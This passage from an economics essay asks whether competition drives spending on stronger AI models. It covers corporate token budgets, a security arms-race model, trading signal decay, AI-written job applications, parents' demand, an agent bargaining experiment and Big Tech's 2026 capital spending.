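But test scores may make cheap models look better than they are. A reader of Garicano and Saa-Requejo's essay replied that Chinese open models appear to be falling further behind, citing a US government evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The reader said independent tests show a wider gap than the developers' own results. If so, some of the premium for closed models pays for capability that the published scores don't measure.

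In 2026, many companies began trying to spend less on AI. Business Standard's *Enterprises face a reckoning in their AI costs* reports that Microsoft cut employees' spending on tokens in August, and that Apple was lowering its daily per-employee limit from $300 to $200 and planned to lower it to $100. Companies are also adopting software that sends each task to the cheapest suitable model. A Google Cloud executive told the newspaper that most of its customers don't need Gemini Pro because the cheaper Gemini Flash is so capable.

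Financiarul's *Cum pot companiile reduce factura AI cu până la 99%* gives an example of how much a company can save by trying a cheaper model first. Processing 1,000 invoices costs about $30 with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and $0.30 with its small Haiku 5.5. If Haiku fails on 300 of them and Opus 5.5 redoes those, the total is $3.90. The company still buys a strong model, but only for the difficult cases. It also has to identify the 300 invoices Haiku got wrong, and a missing invoice number is much easier to detect than a flaw in a legal argument.

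Companies that limit their AI spending don't necessarily switch to weaker models. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the expense-management company Ramp, told IT Brew that business spending on AI had slowed while token use kept growing, mostly because competition between frontier developers had lowered prices. He says companies still buy more powerful models than their tasks require because those models have become so cheap, and that open-weight models remain marginal. Ramp sells tools for controlling such spending and sees only its own customers, but his account is consistent with the OpenRouter data from 2025, in which customers used lower prices to buy better models.

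### Longer tasks need better models

Users may also find harder work for better models, so their needs keep growing. Even a small improvement can matter a lot in a long task. Suppose a task has many steps, and a mistake in any one of them spoils the result. The chance that a model completes the whole task is then:

| Number of steps | 95% reliable at each step | 99% reliable at each step |
|---|---|---|
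| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |

A customer would hardly notice the difference between these models on a single question, but the weaker model is nearly useless for a task with 100 steps. So a model with "90% of the capability" could be a good substitute for some uses but not others. The table exaggerates the difference if models can notice and correct their own mistakes.

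There is some evidence that people bring harder work to AI over time. Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations with its Claude models from one week in February. For each extra year people had used Claude, their requests took almost one more year of schooling to understand. But early users may always have had harder work, and people who got little out of Claude may have stopped using it. New users were also bringing simpler requests, such as questions about sport. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the time a person would have needed to do the average task on Anthropic's website fell by about two minutes.

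More work doesn't always produce more valuable results. In a study MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

One possible explanation is that developers are competing for a fixed amount of attention, in which case 30% more releases will mostly take downloads from one another. Another is that the hardest part was always deciding what to build, testing it and persuading people to use it, and developers still have to do all of that. Downloads may also take time to catch up, or programmers may be writing small tools for a few users.

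If developers are competing for attention, those who don't use AI should lose downloads to those who do. Otherwise, their downloads should hardly change. We can't tell which is happening from the totals alone, but they do show that a large rise in AI use can bring a much smaller benefit to the people it is ultimately for.

### Do competitive businesses choose better models?

If companies bought capability mainly to get ahead, we would expect them to use the best models for their most competitive work. Search engine optimization is close to a pure contest, since only one website can be first in a list of results. OpenRouter's customers paid an average of $1.40 per million tokens sent for this work in late 2025, about eight times what they paid for translation.

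Other competitive fields don't fit so well. Customers paid only $0.16 for legal work, although they were quick to adopt new models for it. For marketing, they hadn't yet moved to the latest version of the model they used most. They used the most capable models for programming and science, with average scores of 51 and 47, and much of that work has no opponent. Translation had the lowest average, at 32. The choice of model seems to depend more on how hard the work is than on how competitive it is. These categories are broad, though, and legal work includes both lawsuits and routine contracts.

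Even programmers didn't always want the most capable model. They mostly preferred Anthropic's models until August 2025, when xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a fast, cheap alternative that took the lead.

Surveys of companies are more consistent with rivalry. The Atlanta Fed (2026) found that American companies spent an average of $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026. Yet *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 80% of companies reported no effect on either employment or productivity over the previous three years. Rivals would spend like this, but the companies also expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, which could explain the spending equally well. Neither survey separates spending on better models from spending on AI in general.

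The fashion for "tokenmaxxing" in early 2026 was more openly competitive. O'Brien (2026), in *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as 'tokenmaxxing' fades as a corporate fad*, describes executives who treated heavy token use as a sign of a good employee. Meta ran an internal competition that rewarded high usage. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said something was wrong if an engineer earning $500,000 a year wasn't using $250,000 worth of tokens.

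By July, companies were cutting back because their costs had risen more than their productivity, so fear of falling behind didn't sustain this spending for long. But employees were competing over how much AI they used, not how good it was, so companies may have dropped the least useful work and kept the same model for the rest.

Researchers could test the effect of rivalry more directly with records like those from Azure, which show each company's industry and its daily use of each model. If rivalry matters, companies should upgrade sooner when a competitor has already upgraded. Researchers would have to account for the possibility that companies in an industry upgrade around the same time because a new model suits them all.

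### Security against attackers who also have AI

A company's needs are hardest to satisfy when somebody is trying to defeat it. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models a defender and an attacker who both invest in AI. In a slightly rearranged form, his model is:

odds of a breach = usual odds × h / (1 + δds)

Here h measures how much AI strengthens the attack, and d is the defender's investment in AI. The other two terms, s and δ, determine how much each unit of d achieves, and s depends on how well informed the defender is about attacks. The attacker's AI raises h, and it also lowers δ by finding ways around existing defences. Bono calls this second effect the adversarial discount.

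Suppose the chance of a breach is 50% before anyone uses AI. The attacker then adopts AI that doubles h and halves δ:

| Defender's AI (δds at the start) | Chance of a breach before | Chance of a breach after | Attacker's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 50% | 67% | 17 points |
| Moderate (1) | 33% | 57% | 24 points |
| Heavy (19) | 5% | 16% | 11 points |

The attacker has more reason to invest in AI against a moderate defence than against none, because there is a defence to weaken. A heavy defence reduces that incentive, because the attacker would still fail most of the time with AI. The defender's best response is always to invest more when the attacker does, so the race can escalate.

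Bono compares attackers and defenders with an "arms race ratio". This is how much one more unit of AI for the attacker raises the chance of a breach, divided by how much one more unit for the defender lowers it. An extra unit helps the defender more if the ratio is below 1 and the attacker more if it is above 1.

For example, suppose the attacker invests a, with h = √(1 + a), δ = 1/(1 + a) and s = 1. Before either side invests, the ratio is 0.5, which favours the defender. After the defender invests 3 units and the attacker invests 1, the ratio is 2.75, with 1.25 coming from stronger attacks and 1.5 from weakening the defences. A defender can therefore start with an advantage and lose it as both sides invest.

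The race still settles in Bono's model, provided that attackers don't wear down defences too quickly and neither side overreacts. One questionable step in his proof puts the defender's response into the attacker's calculation, as if the attacker moved first, whereas in a Nash equilibrium each side takes the other's choice as given. Even if the race settles, cheaper AI would start it again, because an attacker who pays less for AI uses more of it, and the defender then has reason to do the same.

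How soon a defender needs a better model depends partly on how soon attackers can get one. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that two open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. A defender who uses a frontier model may therefore have several months to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can search for them with a freely available model of similar strength. The defender would lose that advantage by keeping the same model for years.

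Companies can improve security by sharing information about attacks, as well as by using a stronger model. Bono finds that adding more systems doesn't favour the attacker when information about attacks on one part of a company's systems fully informs the defence of the others. Without that sharing, the defence can be spread so thin that it has little effect. Companies would also benefit from sharing information with one another, because no single company can see the whole of a campaign against many.

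Bono suggests that companies will do too little of this and spend too much on their own protection, because an attacker who finds one company well defended may choose another. The first company's purchase then comes at the second's expense, as when an advertising agency's purchase helps it take a rival's clients. Bono argues for this conclusion but doesn't derive it from his equations. The rest of the model is also theoretical and doesn't draw on real breaches or security budgets.

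### Traders who find the same signals

Financial traders face a different problem, because they compete for opportunities that disappear as people use them. The spending without net gain that *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* predicts starts from the half-life of a trading signal, which is the time it takes to lose half its value:

half-life = ln 2 / (θ + δ)

θ is the rate at which the signal would fade anyway, and δ is the extra decay caused by AI. (It is unrelated to Bono's δ.) With θ at 1.2% a month and no AI, the half-life is about 58 months. When 70% of institutions use AI, the model gives about 18 months, which means that δ is roughly 2.7% a month.

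Part of this decay comes from crowding. AI systems that learn from the same data reach similar conclusions, so many institutions try to buy the same thing at once and the price moves before most of them can profit. Trading also changes the market the systems learn from, which makes their next predictions less reliable. Institutions respond by buying more data, more computing power and better models, and the signals fade even faster.

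However, this cycle doesn't necessarily create demand for the strongest model. In the formula, δ is proportional to how alike the institutions' predictions are. Halving that similarity, with nothing else changed, would raise the half-life from 18 months to about 27. A trader might therefore gain more from unusual data, or from a model that nobody else has, than from a frontier model that every competitor can also buy. High-frequency traders didn't have this alternative, because different data or a different model didn't help a trader whose order arrived second.

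This is also theory. The paper checks its predictions against simulations fitted to patterns in real data, including the Flash Crash of May 2010. The simulations can show that the mechanism is possible, but they don't establish that AI is what reduced traders' returns.

Competitive uses of this kind are growing, according to Anthropic's data. Between November 2025 and February 2026, automated trading and market monitoring at least doubled its share of traffic from businesses that build Claude into their software. Automated sales outreach, in which companies compete for the same customers, also at least doubled its share. Anthropic doesn't report which models these businesses chose or whether they made any money.

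### Which buyers pay for the frontier?

In February 2026, Opus was the most capable class of model Anthropic offered. Paying users of its website used Opus for 55% of computing and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational tasks. These users pay a subscription, so their main constraint is their usage limit. Businesses that pay by the token were more selective. For every $10 increase in the hourly wage for a type of work, their use of Opus rose by 2.8 percentage points, almost twice the increase among website users. At that rate, the share of a business's tasks that go to Opus would be about 14 percentage points higher for work that pays $70 an hour than for work that pays $20.

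This fits the calculation about mistakes. Correcting the model costs more when the worker's time is expensive, so a higher price per token matters less. It is weak evidence about rivalry, because well-paid work can involve an opponent, as in a lawsuit, or none, as in much of science.

Companies have the best reason to pay for the strongest models when their tasks are long or difficult, their mistakes are expensive, or they face a capable opponent. Programming often involves long or difficult tasks and expensive mistakes, and security can involve all three. For translation, routine correspondence and much office work, a cheaper model is usually good enough, and the main reasons to use a better one are that it is the default or costs little more.

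Rivalry is probably a secondary reason for most of these purchases, but low prices make its importance hard to measure. Rivalry can raise the most a company would pay without changing whether it buys, as it did for the two agencies, whose new model also saved staff time. As long as developers keep undercutting one another, a company that would pay a great deal to get ahead of its rivals will buy the same model at the same price as one that only wants its work done. We would learn how much getting ahead is worth to these companies only if prices rose enough for some of them to stop buying.

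## Does competition push individuals towards better AI?

A job usually goes to one applicant, so an application helps its writer only if it beats the others. If competition pushes individuals towards better AI, we would expect to see that in hiring. Economists have studied millions of job applications from before and after AI could write them. Many applicants quickly started using AI, but they had little reason to want the strongest model.

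### What a tailored letter was worth

Employers used to learn something about applicants from a letter written for their particular job, because writing it took effort. Suppose the effort of writing one is worth $5 to a good programmer and $15 to a weak one, and the better chance of getting work is worth $10 to either. Only the good programmer will write one, so employers can rely on it. The economist Michael Spence described this kind of signal in 1973. If AI writes the letter with no effort from the applicant, both programmers will send one, and employers can no longer use it to tell them apart.

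*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, a website where people around the world bid for short digital jobs. It studied about 61,000 coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024, with budgets of $30 to $250, and the 2.7 million applications for them. Each application had a price and a short written proposal. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score how well proposals were tailored to the job, from 0 to 18, and marked down proposals that workers had copied from their own earlier ones.

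Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of winning a job as much as lowering their price by $26. Workers who spent longer on an application wrote better-tailored proposals and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The average worker spent only about a minute and a half on an application.

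| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| **Average tailoring score** | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| **Price cut worth as much as a better proposal** | $26 | $15 |
| **Applications per job** | 29 | 63 |

The later scores and price cut come from jobs posted after March 2024. Proposals written with Freelancer.com's own AI tool scored 11.9 on average, and workers who spent longer on these proposals tended to score lower. By then, a high score no longer predicted good work.

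Employers filled almost the same share of jobs, but each job received twice as many applications, so an application's chance of success fell by more than half. Applications may have increased because they became easier to write, though other things could also have attracted more applicants.

To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market before ChatGPT and simulated it without informative proposals. In the simulation, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. This happens because employers who can't see who is good choose more on price, and more able workers tend to have higher costs. Average wages fall by 5%. Workers as a group are 4% worse off, even though they no longer spend time on proposals. Employers are about as well off as before, because they hire weaker workers but pay them less.

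The real market didn't go that far, since a better proposal was still worth $15. The simulated workers also lose for a different reason than the two advertising agencies, which paid for advantages that cancelled out. Competing on writing becomes free for the workers, and they lose because they compete harder on price.

### Did applicants with help take jobs from others?

*Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) describes an older trial with more favourable results for writing help. About half of 480,948 people who joined an online labour market in the summer of 2021 got software that suggested corrections to their spelling, grammar and style. Those who got it were 8% more likely to find work, and employers rated them as highly as everyone else.

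Van Inwegen and colleagues think that clearer writing helped employers recognize skills that applicants already had. If so, some of the benefit was absolute, because employers could make better choices. But the software they studied corrected applicants' own writing, whereas a language model can write the whole application.

The trial also couldn't show whether other applicants lost work, as its authors acknowledge. Imagine three cities, each with 100 job seekers and 40 jobs, where help changes only who gets the jobs:

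| Share of job seekers with help | Hired, with help | Hired, without help | Total hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 40% | 40 |
| 50% | 50% | 30% | 40 |
| 100% | 40% | – | 40 |

A trial in the second city would find that help raises a person's chance of getting a job from 30% to 50%, even though no more people have found work than before. To detect the loss to people without help in the second city, researchers have to compare them with people in the first.

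Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, used this design to study job placement assistance for young, educated job seekers in France. They randomly chose what share of job seekers would get assistance in each of 235 local labour markets: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Then they randomly chose which individuals would get it.

Crépon and colleagues found that after eight months, people in the programme were more likely to have found a stable job. But the gains didn't last, and they seemed to come partly at the expense of job seekers outside the programme, especially where jobs were scarce. The programme had very little net benefit. A trial with the same design could measure how much of an AI tool's benefit to applicants comes at the expense of other applicants.

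Freelancer.com's AI tool, launched in April 2023, provides a rougher test because only workers on certain membership plans could use it. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, estimate that access raised a worker's chance of hearing back from an employer by 5.2% compared with workers without access, though this result is fragile. They find no change in total interviewing or hiring.

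If the number of replies was fixed, most of that 5.2% difference would have come from workers without access getting fewer replies. Workers with access sent about 85% of the applications, so they would have gained less than 1%, while workers without access would have lost more than 4%.

The link between tailoring and replies weakened by 52% after the launch, and employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, which are based on past jobs. This probably makes it harder for newcomers to get started. It also limits what applicants can gain from AI, since a better model can't give them a work history.

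### When a cheap model is good enough

Cui and colleagues judged that Freelancer.com's tool wrote letters about as well as GPT-4, then the leading model. The tool came with an $8.95 monthly membership, while GPT-4 cost $20 a month. A worker whose rivals used the tool might have felt pressure to use it too, but had little reason to pay for GPT-4.

This kind of race ends when everyone uses a cheap model. Freelancer.com hadn't reached that point after five months. Almost two-thirds of workers with access had tried the tool, but workers used it for only 17% of all applications.

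A better cover letter may not even win more interviews. According to *Labor market signals* (2026), language models improve letters, particularly those of weaker applicants, but do not increase interview invitations. The improvements are mostly in standard passages that matter little to recruiters. Recruiters who learn that applicants are using AI also place more value on good letters written by people.

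On Freelancer.com, workers who spent more time editing the AI's draft received more job offers. They may have put more effort into applying for jobs that suited them. But if the editing itself helped, an applicant could gain more from a few minutes' editing than from a better model.

Whether AI makes applicants look alike depends on the conditions, according to Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a podcast about Bo Cowgill's research. In some cases, AI makes differences in skill clearer. That could happen if the most skilled applicants also benefit most from AI, which would give them more reason to want a better model.

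The choice of model may also matter more when employers use AI to read applications. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) simulated hiring and found that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 each favoured résumés it had written over those written by people. An applicant would then want whichever model the employer uses, even if a stronger one exists.

The results in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) are less uniform. Models favoured some features of their own writing and marked down others. Letters from the small model GPT-4o-mini did worse partly because they were short, which an applicant could fix by asking for a longer letter.

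### Parents who would rather ban it

The clearest evidence that rivalry raises individuals' demand for AI comes from a study of parents. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) offered about 2,000 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom a three-month premium subscription to a leading AI platform for their teenagers' education. The method gave parents a reason to state the most they would actually pay.

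Parents offered more when they believed more teenagers were using AI. Bursztyn and colleagues estimate that social forces raised the amount they offered by more than 60%.

In follow-up experiments, Bursztyn and colleagues found that learning about other teenagers' use of AI barely changed parents' views of its quality, which suggests that parents weren't taking other families' use as a sign that AI was good. Warnings about possible harm made parents more likely to support banning AI in schools, but didn't change what they would pay for it.

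In Chicago Booth's *Parents trapped between circuits*, some parents supported a ban while letting their own children use AI, and 20% of them feared their children would fall behind. More than 70% of parents said AI would help their children in the short run but might harm them later. The professors in *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* face a similar dilemma over their research assistants.

These experiments are mainly evidence of demand for access to AI. Parents responded to how many teenagers used AI, and the experiments didn't vary how good that AI was. Premium subscriptions often include better models than free accounts, so parents may have been paying partly for quality. But once every teenager had a subscription, the same pressure could keep parents paying without making them want a better model.

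### The race for skill

Parents may also be thinking about what their children will earn. Kuhle (2026), in *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race*, models an educational arms race in which wages follow a lognormal distribution, with many people on moderate pay and a few on very high pay. A person's wage is

wage = A × e^(cy)

where y is skill, A is a baseline and c measures how strongly technology multiplies skill. Each extra point of skill raises pay by the same percentage, so it is worth more dollars to somebody who already has a lot of skill.

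Kuhle used IQ as a stand-in for skill and fitted the formula to American household incomes. He estimates that for a person with an expected IQ of 115, one more point was worth about $4,500 a year in 1975 and $16,600 in 2024, adjusted for inflation.

In a version with rivalry, part of a person's pay comes from outcompeting others. Suppose that part is 40%, and a $700 course would raise one student's expected pay by $1,000 if nobody else took it. If everyone takes the course, each student's pay rises by only about $600. Every student still has a reason to take it, but each ends up about $100 worse off than if nobody had.

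But investment keeps growing in this model because each point of skill makes the next one more valuable to the same person, not because of rivalry. Even someone without rivals might spend as much as they could borrow. The students overinvest, but they don't respond to one another by investing more, because the return on a person's next point of skill falls when others become more skilled.

Kuhle's estimates also assume that differences in skill explain all the inequality in household income, which leaves out luck, inheritance and the number of earners. He extends the model by analogy to companies that train AI agents. In this version, a developer would invest up to its borrowing limit if profits rose exponentially with an agent's skill, but he doesn't test whether they do.

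For individuals, the model depends on technology making skill more valuable. Freelancer.com's writing tool had nearly the opposite effect, because the workers who had written the least tailored letters improved the most. Better AI would give people more reason to compete over skill if it helped the most skilled people more than everyone else.

### Where a better model still pays

Bargaining is a more promising case for the strongest models. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* describes a week in December 2025 when 69 Anthropic employees let Claude models buy and sell their belongings, with a budget of $100 each. Anthropic ran four versions of the market. In two of them, it randomly gave participants either Opus 4.5, then its most advanced model, or the weaker Haiku 4.5, according to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace*.

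VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that sellers with Opus earned $2.68 more per item on average, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. The figures in Anthropic's *Project Deal* put the average deal at about $22, so a better model changed the price by roughly a tenth. A tenth of the price of a car or a house would easily pay for the best model, but these were small items such as a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls.

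Bargaining over a price is close to a pure contest, because the seller loses whatever the buyer saves. If both sides had Opus, their advantages would largely cancel out, so bargaining fits the argument about renewed demand much better than cover letters do.

Simulations give mixed results on whether more capable models negotiate better deals. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), larger versions of the Qwen model got better deals as both buyers and sellers. But in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which simulated supply-chain purchases, the most capable buyer, GPT-5.2, left more of the gains to the seller than smaller models did.

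*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) says the evidence that weaker agents lose is "early", but warns that people with more resources could come to dominate others through their agents. It mentions two possible remedies: giving everyone a baseline service, and letting agents deal only with others of similar capability. Either would reduce what an individual could gain by paying for a better model.

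The employees with the weaker model also didn't realize they were getting worse deals. A company that makes thousands of purchases might notice the difference in its accounts. But a person who overpays by $2.45 for a second-hand snowboard and thinks the price was fair has no reason to upgrade.

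## Is rivalry what drives the spending of AI developers and cloud companies?

American companies expected to spend about 50% more on AI in 2026 than in 2025, but the largest suppliers raised their spending even faster. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 84% more than a year earlier. They may be afraid of falling behind one another, or they may have more customers than they can serve.

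### Record spending and negative cash flow

This money is capital expenditure, or capex, which pays for assets that last for years, here mostly chips and data centres. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capex. According to TradingCenter's *Azioni Meta, ricavi in crescita e cassa negativa*, Meta's operations brought in $32.79 billion in the quarter and its capex was $34.91 billion, so its free cash flow was −$2.12 billion.

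A profitable company can have negative free cash flow because it pays for equipment upfront but spreads the cost over the equipment's useful life when it calculates profit. Alphabet's servers generally have a useful life of six years, so if it buys $60 billion worth, its cash falls by $60 billion immediately but its profit falls by only about $10 billion a year.

Fitzgerald (2026) compiled the companies' capex and their forecasts for the year in *Follow the CAPEX*. The cash flows for Amazon and Microsoft come from Finance.ua, which cites the Financial Times.

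| Company | Capex, third quarter | Change on a year earlier | Free cash flow, third quarter | Capex forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | +118% | −$33.5 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | +114% | −$9.1 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about +30% | $18.6 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | +80% | −$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion |

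The forecasts add up to between $720 billion and $740 billion. Microsoft's growth is the figure that the four companies' total implies.

The combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet and Meta fell from $36.4 billion in one quarter of 2025 to about −$45 billion in the same quarter of 2026. Data centres were one cause, but Alphabet also paid a European Commission fine and bought inventory for the AI systems it sells.

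Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% on 29 October, the day after it published its results, reducing its market value by about $500 billion. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Alphabet's revenue and earnings had missed expectations, so the fall may not have been only an objection to its spending. Its search revenue grew by 12%, when analysts had expected 15%. Amazon's results also disappointed analysts, and its shares fell by about 7%. Microsoft beat expectations and its shares rose by about 4%, even though it was also spending heavily.

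Investors' doubts about the spending were clearer in November. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* cites a Bank of America survey in which only 16% of fund managers wanted companies to increase capital spending, the smallest share since May 2020. More than half expected at least one of the large cloud companies to announce a cut within six months.

### Why the totals differ

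The Financial Times puts the four companies' capex for the quarter at $207 billion, and Fitzgerald at over $210 billion. Nearly all of the difference is in the figures for Amazon. Fitzgerald includes finance leases, under which a company pays for equipment in instalments and treats it much like equipment it owns.

PYMNTS adds Oracle and gets $230.4 billion. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) adds both Oracle and SpaceX and finds that the six companies were spending at a rate of $1 trillion a year.

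Forecasts for 2027 differ even more. Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* reports a forecast from Moody's, a credit-rating agency, that covers six companies. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports one from TrendForce, a market research firm, that includes four Chinese companies. The broadest forecast, from the research firm Gartner, covers AI infrastructure worldwide, according to Mathur's *AI infrastructure spending set to jump 53% to $2.4 trn in 2027*.

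| Forecaster | Who is spending | 2026 | 2027 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzgerald | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta | $720–740 billion | About $1 trillion | About 37% |
| Moody's | The same four, Oracle, CoreWeave | Over $800 billion | Over $1 trillion | About 25% |
| TrendForce | The same four, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu | $957 billion | Over $1.5 trillion | About 60% |
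| Gartner | All buyers | $1.56 trillion | $2.4 trillion | 53% |

Most of the gap between $1 trillion and $2.4 trillion comes from differences in definition, but the forecasters also disagree about growth. Báo Mới's *Chi tiêu cho AI của các tập đoàn công nghệ lớn* reports that Moody's expects growth to slow as investors pay more attention to returns. TrendForce had recently raised its growth forecast from 50% to 60%, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

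Some of the growth in spending reflects higher prices. TrendForce and Gartner both expect servers to cost more, which Gartner attributes partly to the price of memory. If spending rose by 60% and prices by 20%, companies would get only a third more equipment.

Estimates of what Anthropic has agreed to spend on computing also vary, from $518 billion to $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains that the lower figure comes from an earlier, confidential version of Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public. The higher figure is MarketWatch's later estimate and includes spending that may never happen. Adding either figure to the cloud companies' capex would count some of the same spending twice, because Amazon's spending on a data centre and Anthropic's rent for it largely pay for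 the same machines.

### What executives say

On a call in October 2025, Mark Zuckerberg told analysts that he was "very focused on establishing Meta as the leading frontier AI lab", according to Meta's transcript (2025). Bloomberg's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025) quotes him as saying on the same call, "We want to make sure we're not underinvesting."

The first statement is about rivalry, because only one company can be the leading lab. The second is less clear, because a company can underinvest relative to its competitors or to its own opportunities. PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as ‘Superintelligence’ Drive Accelerates* reports that Zuckerberg also said Meta was "aggressively front-loading" capacity so that it would be ready if AI advanced sooner than expected. A company with no competitors might do the same.

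In 2026, executives at the cloud companies talked mostly about customer demand. Hindustan Times quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as saying in July that even $220 billion of capital spending wouldn't meet the demand Amazon had that year, and that he expected the same in 2027. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said the company had raised its forecast mainly because capacity was arriving faster to meet growing demand. In October, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said, "We still have demand that exceeds supply."

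Executives have good reason to emphasize customers when investors worry about costs, so we shouldn't conclude from these statements that they care less about their rivals than Zuckerberg did.

Anthropic's prospectus is more direct about rivalry. Anthropic plans to build AI that helps improve itself and claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading by the blogger thezvi. A prospectus is supposed to warn investors of risks, so it may make the danger sound more certain than Anthropic thinks it is. But it is unusual for a company to describe its central plan as something it must do before its competitors.

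### Five explanations

Rivalry is one of at least five plausible explanations for the spending. Another is that customers have already ordered more capacity than the companies have. A third is that the companies expect future sales to make the investment profitable, and would expect this even if they had no rivals.

The fourth explanation is that managers like running bigger companies, whether or not this benefits shareholders. The fifth is that chip suppliers help pay for the purchases. Portfolio's *Óriási bejelentést tett a Meta* (2026) reports that Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom have said they would buy up to $5 billion of new Meta shares. All three gain if Meta spends more on chips.

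These explanations predict different behaviour:

| Explanation | If investors object | If a rival cuts back | If capacity lies idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | Keep spending while rivals do | Usually spend less | Perhaps keep building for the next model |
| Customers' orders | Keep spending while orders last | Spend more to serve the rival's customers | Stop building |
| Profit without a rival | Keep spending if profits still look likely | Spend the same | Stop building |
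| Managers' taste for size | Keep spending if managers control the votes | Spend the same | Keep building |
| Suppliers' finance | Keep spending while suppliers pay | Spend more if suppliers offer them the rival's share | Keep building while money is cheap |

The word "usually" is there because of Tullock's contest, where a company that had given up might return if the leader cut back.

Subhani (2026), in *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising*, says that technology companies can't slow down because computing capacity is the main source of their competitive advantage. The article calls this "a game of chicken nobody can quit". But if no company can quit, the companies' position is closer to that of the two advertising agencies, each of which did better to buy whether or not the other did. In chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and a driver who is sure the other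 won't swerve does best to swerve. A cloud company playing that game would cut back once it was convinced that its rivals wouldn't.

### When investors object

Meta's shares fell sharply in October 2025 after Zuckerberg said the company would spend even more in 2026. In January 2026, Meta forecast capital expenditure of $115–135 billion for the year, and by October it had raised the forecast to $135–145 billion. The four companies' combined forecasts rose from about $640 billion in January to more than $720 billion in July.

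This doesn't tell us much about their motives, because all five explanations allow spending to continue when investors object. It does help us examine the fourth explanation, since Zuckerberg controls Meta's shareholder votes. Diario UNO's *Meta superó previsiones con ganancias récord* reports that Meta has created a class of non-voting shares to raise money for AI while leaving his control intact. If such control were the main reason for the spending, we would expect Meta's capex to have grown the fastest. But Amazon's grew faster, and Jassy doesn't have such control.

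Microsoft also offered about 60,000 employees voluntary departure. Managers who simply wanted a bigger company would be unlikely to do that, though Microsoft's managers might still take pride in bigger data centres.

Financing from suppliers is too small to explain much of Meta's spending. The $5 billion that the chipmakers may invest is less than 4% of Meta's capex for the year. Moody's found that the six companies it covers generated $644 billion after dividends in the year to June, about 80% of what it expected them to spend in 2026. They could pay for most of their plans themselves but need outside investors for the rest. Moody's warns that higher borrowing costs could eventually slow the companies with less financial flexibility.

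Suppliers have a growing interest in keeping the boom going. By late October, Nvidia had committed to buying $390 billion of supplies and manufacturing capacity, up from $279 billion three months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. If its customers cut back, Nvidia could be left paying for components it can't use.

Nvidia's sales to the largest cloud companies rose 71% from a year earlier, and its sales to smaller AI cloud companies and other businesses almost tripled. There was no sign of a slowdown, but Nvidia's quarter ended on 25 October, three days before Alphabet's results, so these sales don't reflect how buyers responded to the fall in Alphabet's shares.

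A company that wanted to cut its spending might struggle to do so quickly. Meta has committed to about $825 billion of future spending, mostly for data centres and computing capacity. Alphabet has $924 billion of purchase commitments and another $152 billion in obligations such as leases that haven't started. If these companies keep spending in 2027, they may just be honouring contracts they signed when investors were more enthusiastic.

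### When a rival spends less

In October, Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion. Microsoft said other companies had been late in delivering capacity, so competitors had no reason to think it was giving up. The cut would have been a useful test of whether rivalry drives spending if Microsoft had decided it needed less capacity.

The timing doesn't support rivalry as the explanation either. Meta published its results a week before Microsoft, and Alphabet published on the same day as Microsoft. Only Amazon, which reported a day later, could have reacted in its own forecast, and it left that forecast at $220 billion.

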